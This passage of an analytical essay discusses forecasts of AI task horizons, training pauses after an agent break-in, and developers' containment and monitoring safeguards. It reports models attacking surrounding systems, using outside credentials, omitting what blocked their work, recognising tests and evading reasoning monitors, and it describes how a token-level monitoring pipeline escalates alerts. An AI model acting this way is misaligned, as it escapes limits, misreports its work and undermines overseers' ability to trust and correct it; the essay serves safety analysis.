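| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if extra computing power helps less and less | About 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
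| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | About 7 years |

These delays are much longer than 6.7 months because the slowdown in the forecast is permanent. The harder milestones also come later, so more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated their dates using a doubling time of seven months, and progress has since become faster. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, public models would reach one-month tasks with 50% reliability around September 2027. A slowdown that began in 2028 would be too late to delay that milestone. An accident that frightened investors now but reduced computing power only after 18 months would not delay it either.

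### When AI does some of the research

The forecasts also assume that experiments limit progress and that extra research labour doesn't help. That rules out an AI that speeds up research enough to keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips. When human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth of computing power still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AIs doing research could make a much larger difference, because a developer can run thousands of copies.

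*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, predicted that AI would do a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have now reached that length. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI assistance probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

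Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that growth in Anthropic's training computing power had not sped up over the same period. This counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without more chips. A shortage of chips could still stop research from going more than several times faster than today. Some better algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs.

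The speed-up at Anthropic has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running pseudonymous thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause was large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic may have had the same one-time improvement a year later. This explanation fits the public data well, but METR saw private data that might contradict it.

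If AI assistance is the main cause of progress, a loss of funding delays progress less. For example, if growth in computing power accounts for only half of progress and AI-assisted research supplies the other half regardless, the year of slow growth would cause a delay of 3.3 months instead of 6.7.

AI assistance also affects whether a delay lasts. If progress doubles in speed for an outside reason, such as a new source of chips, developers make up lost work twice as fast, and a 25-day delay this year shrinks to 12 or 13 days. If progress speeds up because AI systems improve, a full halt also postpones the speed-up, and the whole 25-day delay remains. Halting internal use is therefore more valuable than halting sales, because internal use is where AI speeds up research.

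### What the developers did with the time

OpenAI described its new safeguards as monitoring, alignment and security. The security measures are mostly containment. The table sorts the measures OpenAI reported in August 2026.

| Purpose | Measures | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger isolation for code that models write; tighter limits on internet access; fewer shared services and standing permissions; better protection of model weights | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" |
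| Monitoring | Automatic checks of models' internal activity, reasoning and actions during training and tests that involve tools | About 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models |
| Alignment | Better detection of unsafe behaviour when rewarding models; training in honesty about their own actions; less exploitation of weak tests and oversight | No figure given |

OpenAI says its staff spent the two-week pause strengthening the containment of its research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses, and extending monitoring to more work. This kind of engineering suits a short pause because staff know what to build and can test whether it works. Some of it may not have required new methods, since OpenAI believes, from testing afterwards, that the safeguards it already used on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

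In the monitoring system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine what the model did and any available reasoning. If they find a probable breach of a critical boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

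Monitoring that adds 20% to computing needs could slow OpenAI down more than its pauses did. If the company monitored everything it did with its chips, it would need 20% more of them for the same work. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, acquiring them would take about 2.4 months. The real increase is smaller because the 20% applies only to running the monitored models, and it varies widely between tasks. Even if those models used only a third of OpenAI's computing power, the delay would be about 26 days, slightly longer than the two pauses combined.

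Alignment work received more attention during the longer hold on the largest run. OpenAI used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and to gather evidence before going ahead. It also promised more computing power for research into how its models reason, according to Axios. It gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved work into its more secure environments. Containment can help alignment by giving researchers a safer place to study a model that misbehaves.

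The first results looked very good. OpenAI took the hardest exercises from the test that had led to the break-in and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission to act.

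But OpenAI attributed these improvements to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more consistent grading during reinforcement learning. Much of that work must have begun before July. OpenAI also designed the first test around a failure it had just spent weeks studying, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about situations that nobody had thought to test.

### How the next models behaved

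Models released in the autumn mostly did well in their developers' tests. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model in the case that UK government testers had reported.

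OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) gave more mixed results. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra had, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its programming agent.

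Both companies' models also became more aware of being tested. Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

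Test awareness can make a low failure rate almost meaningless. For example, a model might suspect a test in 96% of scenarios and behave perfectly in all of them. If it misbehaved in 3% of scenarios overall, it would be misbehaving in three quarters of those where it suspected nothing. This example isn't an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, and a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. But outsiders can't rule out such a pattern from the failure rate alone.

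Even if the improvements are real, they don't show what the pauses achieved, because nobody trained a second version of Astra or Mythos without a pause. The new models also differed from the old ones in size, data and training methods, and the developers would have tried to correct embarrassing behaviour even without a pause. A fairer test would make two versions of one partly trained model, one with the methods developed during a pause and one without, and compare them on kinds of misbehaviour that neither version's developers had prepared for. This would show how much the new methods help, but not whether researchers needed a pause to develop them.

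### Whether to take the time now or later

Larsen and colleagues considered time most valuable just before general AI arrives, and developments since 2022 have strengthened part of their case. AI assistants can now do much more research, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Researchers can also study real break-ins by agents, which were mostly hypothetical in 2022. A month of alignment research in 2028 might achieve far more than a month today.

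*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed timing a slowdown by model capability instead of waiting for an accident. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's reasoning. This would give developers time when models were close to a dangerous level, and they would know in advance what they had to accomplish with it.

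Pachocki also gave a reason not to wait. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects today's main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable and models to become better at recognizing tests. Later models would then resemble the dangerous ones more closely but be harder to study. Some of what researchers can learn from a model that reasons openly and rarely recognizes tests may be impossible to learn from its successors.

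Some preparation also takes calendar time, however good the research assistants are. Governments have to negotiate, companies have to agree on measurements, and engineers have to rebuild data centres. Pachocki's limits already face a measurement problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so their loss per token is lower for the same quality of prediction. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and an equally good one splits it into 140, the second model's loss per token is about 29% lower. A common limit on loss per token would stop the second model's developer too early unless everyone measured loss per character or corrected for the difference.

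In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, for example, so a developer could stay below the limit and still make its agents much more capable. Kaplan and Pachocki agree that shared measures are needed, but settling the details could easily take longer than any training pause in 2026.

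A simple comparison shows where people disagree. Let a month of delay now be worth 1, and a month just before general AI be worth *v*. Let *p* be the chance that developers can still obtain the later month and learn from it. Waiting is better when

p × v > 1

If *v* is 5, the low end of Larsen and colleagues' estimate, waiting is better as long as *p* is above 20%. If *v* is 10, *p* only has to be above 10%. Someone who expects a close race at the end, with models hiding their behaviour and researchers unable to detect it, might well put *p* below 10%, while someone who expects agreed limits and capable AI assistants would put it far higher.

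The comparison assumes that pausing for a month now leaves one less month to pause later, which isn't always true. A pause can make a later one harder if it exhausts customers' patience or a lead over competitors. But it can also make a later one easier if developers build the monitoring they would need, learn how to stop quickly, or agree on what should make them stop. These benefits depend more on what developers do during the pause than on its length. They are also the main way an early accident could help later, since nobody can choose when an accident happens.
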